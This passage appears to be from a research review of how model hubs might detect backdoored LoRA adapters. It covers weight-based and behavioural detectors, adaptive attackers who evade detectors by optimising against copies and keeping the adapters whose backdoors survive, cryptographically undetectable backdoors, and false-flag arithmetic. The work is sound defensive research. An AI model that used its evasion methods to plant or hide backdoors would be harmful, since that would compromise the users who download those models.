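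All four families were in the training set, so this is a more efficient way to cover known base models. A fifth family would still need its own probes and reference, and labelled models to train them. A useful follow-up would keep the shared part fixed and measure how few labelled models a new family needs.

The method also depends on knowing which models have a common origin. Replacing 5 per cent of each family's training models with models from other families lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and replacing 10 per cent lowered it by 3.6 to 5.3. Clustering the weights can identify the origin. A standard algorithm sorted 2,988 models of the same architecture into their three families without a mistake. A hub could use this to find the base model of a checkpoint whose uploader had merged an adapter into it. The three families had been pretrained separately, so the result may not hold for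 closely related base models.

### Encoders for many architectures

Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, deal with differences in shape by converting a network's code into a graph that records which dimensions of its matrices refer to the same hidden units. In the graph, each set of these units is an "interface", and each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, is a "module" that connects interfaces.

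This keeps the graph small. A transformer with 85 million parameters has 301 interfaces, whereas a graph with one node per unit would have about 84,000 nodes. An encoder can therefore compare all the interfaces with each other, and the same encoder accepts networks of different widths and depths.

Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 small transformers with 100 architectures and kept some of the architectures out of the encoder's training set. The encoder ranked networks within an unseen architecture better than the alternatives they tried, even when those networks were larger than any it had trained on. This is full transfer, unlike the results from refitting, because the encoder had not trained on these architectures.

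But the networks differed in performance, a much more visible property than a backdoor. Ranking networks within each architecture also does not require scores to be comparable between architectures. An encoder could rank every group correctly and still score all the networks in one group higher than those in another. Lelle's detector failed this way when the rank changed. A hub that used one threshold for all base models would need comparable scores.

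An encoder of this kind could take the base model and the adapter as input together, and so account for what an update does in that particular model, which none of the backdoor detectors can do. Using it for adapters would take further work, because it handles the reordering of hidden units but not the factorisation ambiguity, which the classifier would need another way to remove. Size is also an obstacle, since the largest networks on which Kozyra and Bronstein report full training steps have about 355 million parameters, a twentieth of a 7-billion-parameter language model.

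### Running the model instead

Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapted model, and it transferred to new base models much better than the weight statistics did. It tries about 40 prefixes on prompt injections and flags an adapter if some prefix gets them past the filter much more often than the rest. With the threshold from Qwen 1.5B, it correctly classified all seven adapters on Qwen 7B and all four on Llama 1B. Only two of those 11 were clean, so the test provides almost no information about false alarms.

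This detector has trouble with new triggers instead. For the adapters that responded to the "system override" phrase, Lelle calculated scores without any prefixes resembling it. The three backdoored adapters scored between 0.019 and 0.031 and the one clean adapter scored 0.029, so the detector could not tell them apart. The clean adapter also exceeded the threshold of 0.025, so it would be a false alarm even though the threshold came from the same base model.

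*Watch the Weights* proposes a method that requires no labelled adapters, which would spare a hub from building a calibration set for every base model. However, the method also has to run the model, which rules it out for image adapters that a hub may not legally run and slows screening for all the others.

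## Attackers who know about the detector

In the transfer tests, detectors missed backdoors in adapters whose makers had not tried to avoid detection. An attacker who knows that a hub screens its uploads could design an adapter to pass. How likely this is to work depends on what the attacker knows.

### Four levels of knowledge

| The attacker knows | What this allows | Adapter backdoor detectors tested |
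|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | Making an ordinary backdoor | All three |
| The method | Guessing which properties of the weights look suspicious | None |
| The method and the training data | Training a close copy of the detector | PEFTGuard |
| The detector itself | Checking in advance whether an adapter will pass | None |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker at the lowest level and describe robustness to adaptive attackers as an open problem. Lelle's experiments are at the same level. The noise and rescaling tests on image adapters are too, because an uploader can make those changes without knowing how the detector works. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes an adapter and can't influence what the defender does next, but they also test one who trains a copy of PEFTGuard. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD at the highest level, but MNTD doesn't read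 weights.

The third level is realistic because PADBench is public and the PEFTGuard paper gives the classifier's training settings. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built their adapters from public datasets and released their code, so an attacker could also produce a similar calibration set for their detector.

### PEFTGuard against an attacker with a copy

To test robustness, Sun and colleagues took backdoored film-review adapters for Llama-2-7B, all of which PEFTGuard had detected, and altered their weights after training. Some of the changes were random noise, and the rest were optimised against a second classifier trained on the same data and with the same settings as PEFTGuard. The table shows some of the results, with averages for attack success and ordinary accuracy.

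| Change to the weights | Adapters that passed | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Strong random noise | 0% | 79% | 65% |
| Optimised, mild | 34% | 94% | 97.1% |
| Optimised, moderate | 65% | 79% | 97.1% |
| Optimised, strong (first method) | 92% | 14% | 45% |
| Optimised, strong (second method) | 100% | 46% | 96.9% |

Random noise never let an adapter evade PEFTGuard, even when it was strong enough to ruin many of the adapters. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Sun and colleagues do not report whether PEFTGuard also flags clean adapters with the same noise. If it does, it may only be detecting the noise.

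Random noise is also a poor substitute for an informed attacker. Suppose a detector adds up $n$ inputs with coefficients of equal size, and every input changes by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If all the changes push the score the same way, their combined effect is proportional to $n\varepsilon$. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the typical effect is proportional to $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. PEFTGuard takes $2^{30}$ numbers as input for each Llama-2-7B adapter. In a simple detector with that many inputs, coordinated changes would be $\sqrt{2^{30}}=32{,}768$ times as effective as random ones of the same size. PEFTGuard is more complicated than a weighted sum, but the same effect probably explains much of the difference between tests with random noise and tests with an informed attacker.

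Sun and colleagues conclude that PEFTGuard is highly robust because evading it significantly degrades the model. The averages partly support this. With the first strong method, 92 per cent of the adapters passed, but their backdoors rarely worked and they had become bad at classifying film reviews. But in the table's other rows for optimised attacks, ordinary accuracy hardly changed. An adapter altered in those ways would still look useful to the people who download it, and any damage would be limited to the backdoor.

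That cost was small in the mild setting. The average attack success rate of 94 per cent covers all the altered adapters, including those that PEFTGuard caught. The 34 per cent that passed might have had weaker backdoors than the rest, but there is a limit to how much weaker. Even if every adapter that PEFTGuard caught had a perfect backdoor, the ones that passed must have averaged at least

$$\frac{0.94-0.66\times 1}{0.34}\approx 0.82.$$

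So about a third of the adapters passed, and on average their backdoors still worked at least 82 per cent of the time.

The averages are even more misleading for the second strong method. All of these adapters passed, and their mean attack success rate was 0.455, with a standard deviation of 0.481. If the standard deviation describes the spread between adapters, as seems likely, it is almost as large as it can be. For success rates $X$ between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average of $X(1-X)$ is

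$$\mu(1-\mu)-s^2 = 0.455\times0.545-0.481^2\approx 0.017.$$

The product $X(1-X)$ is close to zero only when $X$ is close to 0 or 1, so nearly every backdoor must have either kept working almost fully or nearly stopped working. At least about a quarter of the adapters must have kept a success rate above 90 per cent, and probably around 40 per cent did. These adapters passed the detector, had working backdoors and classified ordinary reviews about as well as before.

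An attacker needs only one altered adapter that passes the detector and still has a working backdoor. Attackers know the trigger, so they can easily find out which backdoors survived and discard the other adapters. The most relevant figure for a hub is therefore the share of altered adapters that pass and still work. Sun and colleagues do not report this share, but their averages imply that it is far from negligible.

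The test may also overstate how much evasion weakens the backdoor, because Sun and colleagues altered only finished adapters and do not describe any attempt to preserve the backdoor. An attacker who accounted for the detector during training might weaken it less, but none of the three adapter studies measured this. On the other hand, the results come from one dataset and one base model, and the attacker had exactly the same training data as the defender. An attacker with a less accurate copy of the detector would probably do worse.

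### Must a working backdoor leave a trace?

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect an informed attacker to try to make the malicious update less concentrated, and argue that this would make the backdoor less effective. They offer no experiment, but there is a reasonable argument behind the claim. The base model has no backdoor, so whatever makes the adapted model respond to the trigger must be in $\Delta W$. The response also has to be strong enough to override the model's normal answer. If the update must shift a layer's output by at least $\delta$ on a triggered input $x$, then its largest singular value satisfies

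$$\sigma_1\ge\frac{\lVert\Delta W x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\ge\frac{\delta}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

An attacker cannot shrink the update below this limit without weakening its effect on the trigger.

The limit helps a detector only if a backdoor needs a larger shift than ordinary fine-tuning does. Clean adapters also have to change the model's answers, so their shifts may be just as large. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the largest singular value was one of the two least informative statistics in their experiments.

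A detector that summarises the weights can also miss information they contain. Of the 20 statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use, 16 depend only on singular values, which contain no information about direction. In principle, a backdoored adapter and a clean one could therefore have the same values for all 16, though this doesn't prove that anyone could train such a backdoored adapter.

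A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the backdoored adapters in its training set from the clean ones. Some of those differences may be side effects of how the attackers happened to train their adapters, and the classifier's training does not favour differences that a backdoor needs over those that usually accompany one.

The existing experiments mostly support this argument. PEFTGuard missed most backdoors with unfamiliar triggers, even though nobody had tried to hide them. It also detected the poisoned AdaLoRA adapters, whose backdoors were ineffective, so the trace it had learned there did not depend on a working backdoor. Conversely, in the robustness test, many backdoors still worked after PEFTGuard stopped flagging the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers made backdoors less conspicuous in a model's parameters.

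Attackers may still have to give up some effectiveness to gain stealth. Across the optimised changes, backdoors tended to get weaker as more adapters passed the detector. But an average trade-off doesn't protect a hub if an attacker can pick out the exceptions. To show that a working backdoor must leave a detectable trace, researchers would have to let attackers train against the detector and select their best results, and still find no adapter that passes with a working backdoor.

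### Provably undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use cryptography to prove that at least one kind of neural network can contain backdoors that leave no trace an efficient detector can find.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This includes every practical weight classifier. One of their two main theorems applies to any training procedure but concerns detectors that can only query the model. The backdoor in that theorem checks the input for a valid digital signature, and they do not try to hide this check from someone who reads the weights.

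The theorem that matters for weight classifiers is about a network with a single hidden layer of random features. Its output is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right),$$

where $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product of the input with a random vector $g_i$. Training chooses only the output weights $w_i$, while the $g_i$ and $b_i$ keep their random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. On that assumption, for any distribution of training data, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in this kind of network that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the trainer can arrange that activating the backdoor changes at most about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of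 the input's $d$ entries.

The trainer follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Instead of truly random vectors, the network gets vectors $g_i$ that look random but have a hidden regularity. For a secret vector $\omega$, every $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $\omega$ to any input therefore moves every cosine by half a turn, and

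$$\cos\big(2\pi(t+k+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos(2\pi t)$$

for any whole number $k$. All the features change sign, and so does the network's answer. Anyone who knows $\omega$ can check for the regularity easily. Without it, distinguishing these vectors from truly random ones is at least as hard as the lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

This backdoor leaves a regularity in the weights that an unlimited search would find, but no efficient detector can use it if the hardness assumption holds. Arguing that a working backdoor must be somewhere in the weights therefore does not show that an efficient detector can find it.

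The theorem does not directly cover LoRA adapters. Its network has one hidden layer that never trains, whereas a language model has many layers and LoRA adjusts both $A$ and $B$ over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The proof also depends on knowing exactly how honest random features are distributed, and nobody has a comparable description of honest LoRA adapters, which vary with the data, the settings and the base model. The attacker also activates the theorem's backdoor by slightly changing numerical inputs, while a language-model trigger usually consists of words.

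For altered pretrained models, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) claims a guarantee similar to that of the 2022 theorem. Its clean reference is a backdoor-free model with added random noise.

Attackers who can only poison training data may find it harder to avoid detection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably not meet their standard, because existing defences can find its statistical traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If ordinary training can teach the model a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

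Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the backdoored models applied it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, neither set of models did better than guessing.

This result is of little direct use to a hub that screens weights. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which the hub does not have. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result applies only if the attacker used ordinary training on poisoned data, and a hub cannot tell from the weights whether the uploader set some of them directly.

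### Secret detectors, retraining and combined tests

A hub could keep its detector secret, but to be effective it would have to keep the training adapters secret too. Sun and colleagues gave their attacker the training data and settings but not the classifier, and the attack still worked. They did not test an attacker with different training data, so it is unclear how much protection secrecy would add. A hub also reveals something about its detector whenever it accepts or rejects an upload, and an attacker with several accounts could learn from these decisions. Limiting repeated uploads and delaying decisions would slow the attacker down.

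Security engineers usually prefer designs that stay secure when the attacker knows everything except a key that is easy to replace. The random component that Xu and colleagues added to MNTD at inspection follows this principle. A hub could train many weight classifiers and choose among them at random, but this would help only if an adapter altered to pass one often failed the others. Changes optimised against one PEFTGuard classifier frequently worked against another trained on the same data, so the hub would need classifiers that differ in more than their random starting points. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the accuracy a hub claims.

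Retraining the detector on adapters that evaded it is sensible, and training on more kinds of attack improved PEFTGuard's results on unfamiliar ones. But the hub must first find the evasive adapters by some other means, and attackers can then adjust to the new detector. Goldwasser and colleagues warn of such cat-and-mouse games when neither side has a proof. Because an uploaded file stays the same while detectors improve, the hub could scan old uploads again and catch an adapter that passed a year earlier, though only after people had downloaded it.

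Combining tests is more promising if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two detectors each miss 34 per cent of altered adapters. If their misses are unrelated, about 12 per cent of altered adapters will pass both. If both detectors learned the same traces from the same data, nearly 34 per cent could pass. An attacker who knows about both can also try to evade them at once, so a second weight classifier would probably add less than a test that runs the model. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude from the TrojAI programme that no single safeguard is sufficient. They recommend combining checks on a model's origin and data with input filtering and continuous monitoring.

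Some defences try to remove backdoors without having to detect them. Sun and colleagues mixed the weights of a backdoored film-review adapter with those of the original model, then trained on clean reviews. The attack success rate fell from 100 to 7.2 per cent, close to the 4.6 per cent expected without a backdoor, while ordinary accuracy fell from 96.9 to 96.1 per cent. This method requires clean data for the adapter's task, which a hub often lacks, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who had prepared for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some methods can remove even undetectable backdoors, but the guarantee of removing all of them requires the correct answers to have a particular mathematical structure, which nobody has established for language tasks.

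A hub could also stop accepting finished weights for its most sensitive uses. Uploaders would instead submit their data and training settings, and the hub would train the adapters itself with its own random numbers. This would prevent uploaders from editing weights directly or tampering with the randomness, as in the 2022 construction. They could still poison the data, but the hub could inspect it and would know exactly how each adapter was trained. The hub could then train clean adapters in the same way for comparison, and weight classifiers have worked best under those conditions. However, the hub would need enough computing power for every training run, and many uploaders may be unable or unwilling to share their data.

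## What a reported accuracy means for screening a model hub

A detector with a perfect test score could still be of little use to a hub, even if no uploader tries to evade it. Backdoored adapters are probably rare, so even a small false positive rate could produce far more false flags than real ones. The published tests are too small to rule out such a rate. Some also don't show whether the detector recognised backdoors or some other difference between the backdoored and clean adapters.

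### False flags on a large hub

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false positives among 50 clean test adapters for each base model. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false flags among $n$ clean adapters is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

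For 50 adapters, this gives 5.8 per cent. The real rate may be much lower, but a test of this size can't show that.

Now take a hub with 100,000 adapters, of which 100 have backdoors. If $\pi$ is the share of adapters with backdoors and $t$ is the share of those that the detector catches, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table assumes that the detector catches all 100. The last column shows how many clean adapters a test would need, with no false flags, to support each rate at 95 per cent confidence.

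| False positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Clean test adapters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5,810 | 1.7% | 50 |
| 1% | 999 | 9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% | 29,956 |

The results for the three base models together include 150 clean adapters and no false flags, which lowers the upper limit on the average false-flag rate to 2 per cent. A 2 per cent rate would still produce nearly 2,000 false flags. The detector caught all 50 backdoored adapters, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at 5.8 per cent. This uncertainty matters less, because missing 5.8 per cent would only reduce the number caught from 100 to 94.

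Accuracy on a balanced test set is even less informative, because it combines misses and false flags. One of the PEFTGuard classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained was 98.3 per cent accurate. Its false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all its errors were misses, to 3.3 per cent, if they were all false flags. On this hub, the upper figure would mean about 3,300 false flags. A program that passed every adapter would be 99.9 per cent accurate on the same hub.

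The problem is worst for Lelle's weight detector. Its threshold is the highest value among four clean adapters, so it could not have flagged any of them. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one in five chance of being falsely flagged, because each of the five is equally likely to have the highest value.

The largest test for false flags, by Africa and colleagues, used 627 unrelated image adapters. Even its upper limit on the false-flag rate, about 0.5 per cent, would allow nearly 500 false flags per 100,000 clean adapters.

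These limits account only for chance in the choice of test adapters. They hold only if the clean adapters on the hub resemble those in the test, which came from a few known datasets and a narrow range of settings. On more varied uploads, the false positive rate could be above the limit.

The number of backdoored adapters on real hubs is also unknown, but a count of ordinary malware suggests how rare malicious uploads can be. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. If backdoors were equally rare, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would raise about 3,300 false flags to find five real cases. For half its flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.5 in a million,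 and confirming a rate that low would take about two million clean adapters. Learned backdoors may be much more common, since they are harder to find than malicious code. Even rare malicious uploads can do harm, as users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times.

### High scores for the wrong reason

A larger test set does not help if the clean and backdoored adapters differ in some way besides the backdoor. The detector may detect that difference instead, and would then score as well on a thousand adapters as on fifty.

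In Lelle's adapters for Qwen 7B, the random seed affected the statistic more than poisoning did, and the values from two of the seeds did not overlap. If Lelle had trained all the clean adapters with the lower-scoring of these seeds and all the backdoored ones with the other, the AUC would have been 1.000. Because Lelle used several seeds in both groups, the results correctly show that the statistic is a poor detector on this model.

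Each of the common confounds has a control that would expose or remove it.

| Confound | Control | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Different training data | Train both groups on the same dataset | Sun and colleagues; Lelle; Africa and colleagues for age |
| Different random seeds | Use the same seeds in both groups | Lelle, for most adapters |
| Different training length or settings | Fix the settings, or randomise them and check that the classifier's inputs do not predict them | Lelle fixed them; Africa and colleagues randomised and checked several |
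| Different training software | Use the same software for both groups, then test on adapters made with other software | Lelle did the first part |
| Near-duplicates in the calibration and test sets | Keep adapters that share data or a maker on the same side of the split | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used separate slices of data; Han and colleagues used separate people |
| Failed backdoors with positive labels | Measure each adapter's attack success rate and report failed backdoors separately | Lelle measured the rates |

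Lelle's careful controls still left a small difference in how often training examples were repeated. Lelle trained every adapter for 200 steps of 16 examples, or 3,200 examples in total. The clean adapters had 546 different examples, each used about 5.9 times. With 24 additional poisoned examples, each was used about 5.6 times. This difference could matter because poisoning increased the average size of the updates by only 1 to 3 per cent. Adding 24 correctly labelled examples to the clean training sets would show whether the additional data contributed to the increase.

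Training software could easily become a confound if a hub built its calibration set from real uploads. Two popular programs had produced about two thirds of the image adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed. If the confirmed malicious adapters came mostly from one program and the clean ones mostly from the other, a classifier could learn to tell the programs apart instead of detecting malicious adapters. Lelle used a single training library, which rules out this confound but leaves open how the detector would perform on adapters made with other software.

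The most informative check for near-duplicates is to score the detector on both a random split and a split that keeps related adapters on the same side. A much lower score on the second split would suggest that the detector had been recognising near-copies. Africa and colleagues reduced this risk by training each adapter on its own subset of images and randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the images.

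They also shuffled the labels and retrained their classifier, and the AUC fell to 0.50. This check can catch mistakes in the evaluation, such as test labels leaking into training, but it can't detect a confound. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the dataset as well as their link to the subject, so a classifier that had relied entirely on the dataset would also fall to chance.

The right label for an adapter with a failed backdoor depends on what the hub is screening for. Lelle's weight detector flags an adapter whose backdoor never worked, while a detector that runs the model passes it. Lelle counts the pass as correct, and by that standard the flag is a false alarm. The flag would be correct if the hub were screening for poisoned training data.

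Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues label adapters by their training data and do not report attack success rates. Some of the adapters with 1 per cent poisoning may therefore have no working backdoor. If so, the perfect score measures how well the detector recognises poisoned training, and a hub could not use it to estimate how many working backdoors the detector would catch.

### Weight reading as a first pass

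A hub can run the adapters that a weight detector flags and check their behaviour for a backdoor, instead of blocking them all. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues present their method as a form of triage.

Screening adapters by their weights first takes much less computation than running every one. Computing Lelle's weight statistic for 100,000 adapters would take at most 28 hours on one ordinary processor core. Lelle's behavioural detector, with 20 prefixes and 60 prompt injections, needs 1,200 model outputs per adapter, or 120 million for the whole hub. Testing only the 5,910 adapters flagged in the example above would take about 7 million outputs.

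The second test also removes false flags. If the weight detector flags 5.8 per cent of clean adapters and the behavioural test then flags 1.7 per cent of those, the overall false positive rate is

$$0.058\times0.017\approx0.001,$$

or 0.1 per cent, at which about half the final flags would be correct. The catch rates multiply in the same way, so any backdoor that either test misses gets through.

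However, a second test does not make a low overall false positive rate easier to demonstrate. To show that the behavioural test flags at most 1.7 per cent of the clean adapters that reach it, a hub would need to run it on about 173 of them with no false flag. Only clean adapters that the weight detector has wrongly flagged reach the behavioural test, and at a rate of 5.8 per cent, the hub would have to check about 3,000 clean adapters to find 173. It would need the same number to show that a single test has a false positive rate of at most 0.1 per cent. The hub could use any clean adapters if it assumed that the two tests make unrelated errors, but a harmless adapter with unusual training might well trigger both.

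A hub could also rank adapters by score and test as many as its resources allow, starting from the top. Africa and colleagues suggest using their detector's confidence to decide which adapters to review first. Ranking avoids a fixed threshold, which may be wrong for a new base model, but adapters should be ranked only against others for the same base model.

### Lelle's combined detector

Lelle combined weight and behavioural tests in a different way, flagging an adapter if either test is positive. The behavioural test measures $r_p$, the share of prompt injections that get past the security filter with prefix $p$. For $m$ prefixes, it computes the average rate and the gap between the most successful prefix and the average:

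$$\text{gap}=\max_p r_p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p.$$

The gap between the best prefix's success rate and the average across prefixes is large when a few prefixes work much better than the rest, and the average is high when many prefixes work. For one adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the best prefix worked every time and the average was 0.30, so the gap was 0.70. For a clean adapter, the gap was about 0.02.

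Lelle tested the detectors on 4 clean and 30 backdoored adapters for Qwen 1.5B. In the table, each single test uses the lowest threshold that flags none of the clean adapters.

| Test | Backdoored adapters caught |
|---|---|
| Behaviour, with prefixes that cite other RFCs | 30 of 30 |
| Behaviour, with no RFC prefixes (gap) | 25 of 30 |
| Behaviour, with no RFC prefixes (average) | 26 of 30 |
| Weights | 30 of 30 |
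| Weights or behaviour | 30 of 30 |

The trigger was an RFC reference, so removing all the RFC prefixes simulates a tester who has not guessed what the trigger looks like. The backdoors this test missed came from adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, where the attack was unreliable. The weight detector caught all of them, though the narrowest margin was only about 1 per cent of the threshold.

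On these adapters, the combination did no better than the weight detector alone. Lelle concludes that on Qwen 7B, where the weight statistic barely works, the combination amounts to the behavioural test alone. The advantage of combining the tests is that one can still work if the other fails, but Lelle has no set of adapters on which each test adds something the other lacks.

If each test had a false positive rate of 5.8 per cent and their errors were unrelated, flagging adapters that failed either test would produce about 11,300 false flags in the earlier example, compared with about 340 if adapters had to fail both. Flagging on either test would also require the hub to run every adapter that passed the weight test.

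Lelle's thresholds show the same effect. Lelle reports perfect separation for the combined rule with any set of prefixes, but the rule's gap threshold of 0.025 comes from the test with RFC prefixes. Without those prefixes, one of the four clean adapters has a gap of 0.028, so the rule would produce at least one false positive at the stated thresholds.

Requiring both tests to flag an adapter, as in a two-stage process, would avoid some false flags but miss more backdoored adapters. Without RFC prefixes, this rule would catch 25 or 26 of the 30 backdoored adapters, depending on which behavioural statistic the hub used. The gap would not help with the "system override" trigger, which has no similar phrases in the standard set of prefixes.

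Searching for the trigger could reduce guesswork in the second stage. Lelle tried a simple search on three clean and three backdoored adapters, starting from 64 random six-token prefixes and improving them over four rounds. The search separated the two groups perfectly, although six adapters are too few to establish much. On the same adapters, an older method called STRIP had an AUC of 0.0. STRIP adds random text to a triggered input and measures how uncertain the model's answers become. It treats unusual certainty as a sign of a backdoor, but here the clean adapters were more certain. A hub therefore also needs to check behavioural tests on the kind of model it wants to screen. STRIP also needs triggered inputs, which a hub does not have.

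### What a flag leaves unanswered

A flag from a weight detector does not identify the trigger or indicate the harm. An adapter that prints "HACKED" could get the same score as one that lets attacks past a security filter. The flag also gives the uploader little explanation. An uploader who learns that an update in layer 21 has unusually high kurtosis cannot check whether this indicates a backdoor or easily contest the decision.

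Running the adapter can fill some of these gaps. Lelle's behavioural test shows which prefixes work, and an analyst can use them to narrow down the trigger. But the test relies on knowing what the adapter is for. Lelle had 60 labelled prompt injections and knew that the wrong answer was "benign". For an adapter that writes stories or answers general questions, a hub would not know which output the attacker wanted, so a successful attack would be much harder to recognise.

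If the behavioural test finds nothing, the flag may be a false alarm, the backdoor may have failed, or the test may not have included anything close to the trigger. A hub would need a policy for these unresolved cases, which could easily outnumber the confirmed ones. The hub might warn users or ask the uploader for the training data, but a weight score alone is weak grounds for accusing someone of an attack.

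### Current screening on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's public documentation from July 2026 does not describe any screening for learned backdoors. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file for malware whenever a user uploads a change, and warns visitors about unsafe files. The documentation also lists scans for leaked passwords and keys, and for dangerous code in pickle files, which can execute code when someone loads a model.

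Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, provide additional scans. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, the tool looks for code inside model files and analyses whether that code is malicious. The page describes this as detecting "malicious behavior in machine learning models", which could be mistaken for a test for backdoors. The equivalent page on Protect AI describes a tool that detects similar file exploits.

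Hugging Face may have unpublished internal checks, and other hubs may have different practices. But Africa and colleagues, who developed the image-adapter detector, do not report any deployment either. In July 2026, they still hoped that trust-and-safety teams and law enforcement would evaluate the detector under more realistic conditions.

The hub's experience with code scanning suggests that false flags would be a practical problem. When JFrog announced its partnership with Hugging Face in 2025, it wrote that existing scanners still generated many false positives. IT Brief New Zealand reported that JFrog's more detailed analysis eliminated over 96 per cent of them, a figure that appears to come from the company. If a behavioural test eliminated the same share of the 5,810 false flags in the earlier example, about 230 would remain alongside the 100 real backdoors, and 30 per cent of the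 remaining flags would be correct.

A weight detector would also have to work alongside the malware scanners. Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, reports that Hugging Face blocked the five malicious models found in November. In the largest of these attacks, according to Faisal, the uploader hid a Windows program after the last block of weights in each file. A classifier that reads only the weights would not have detected it.
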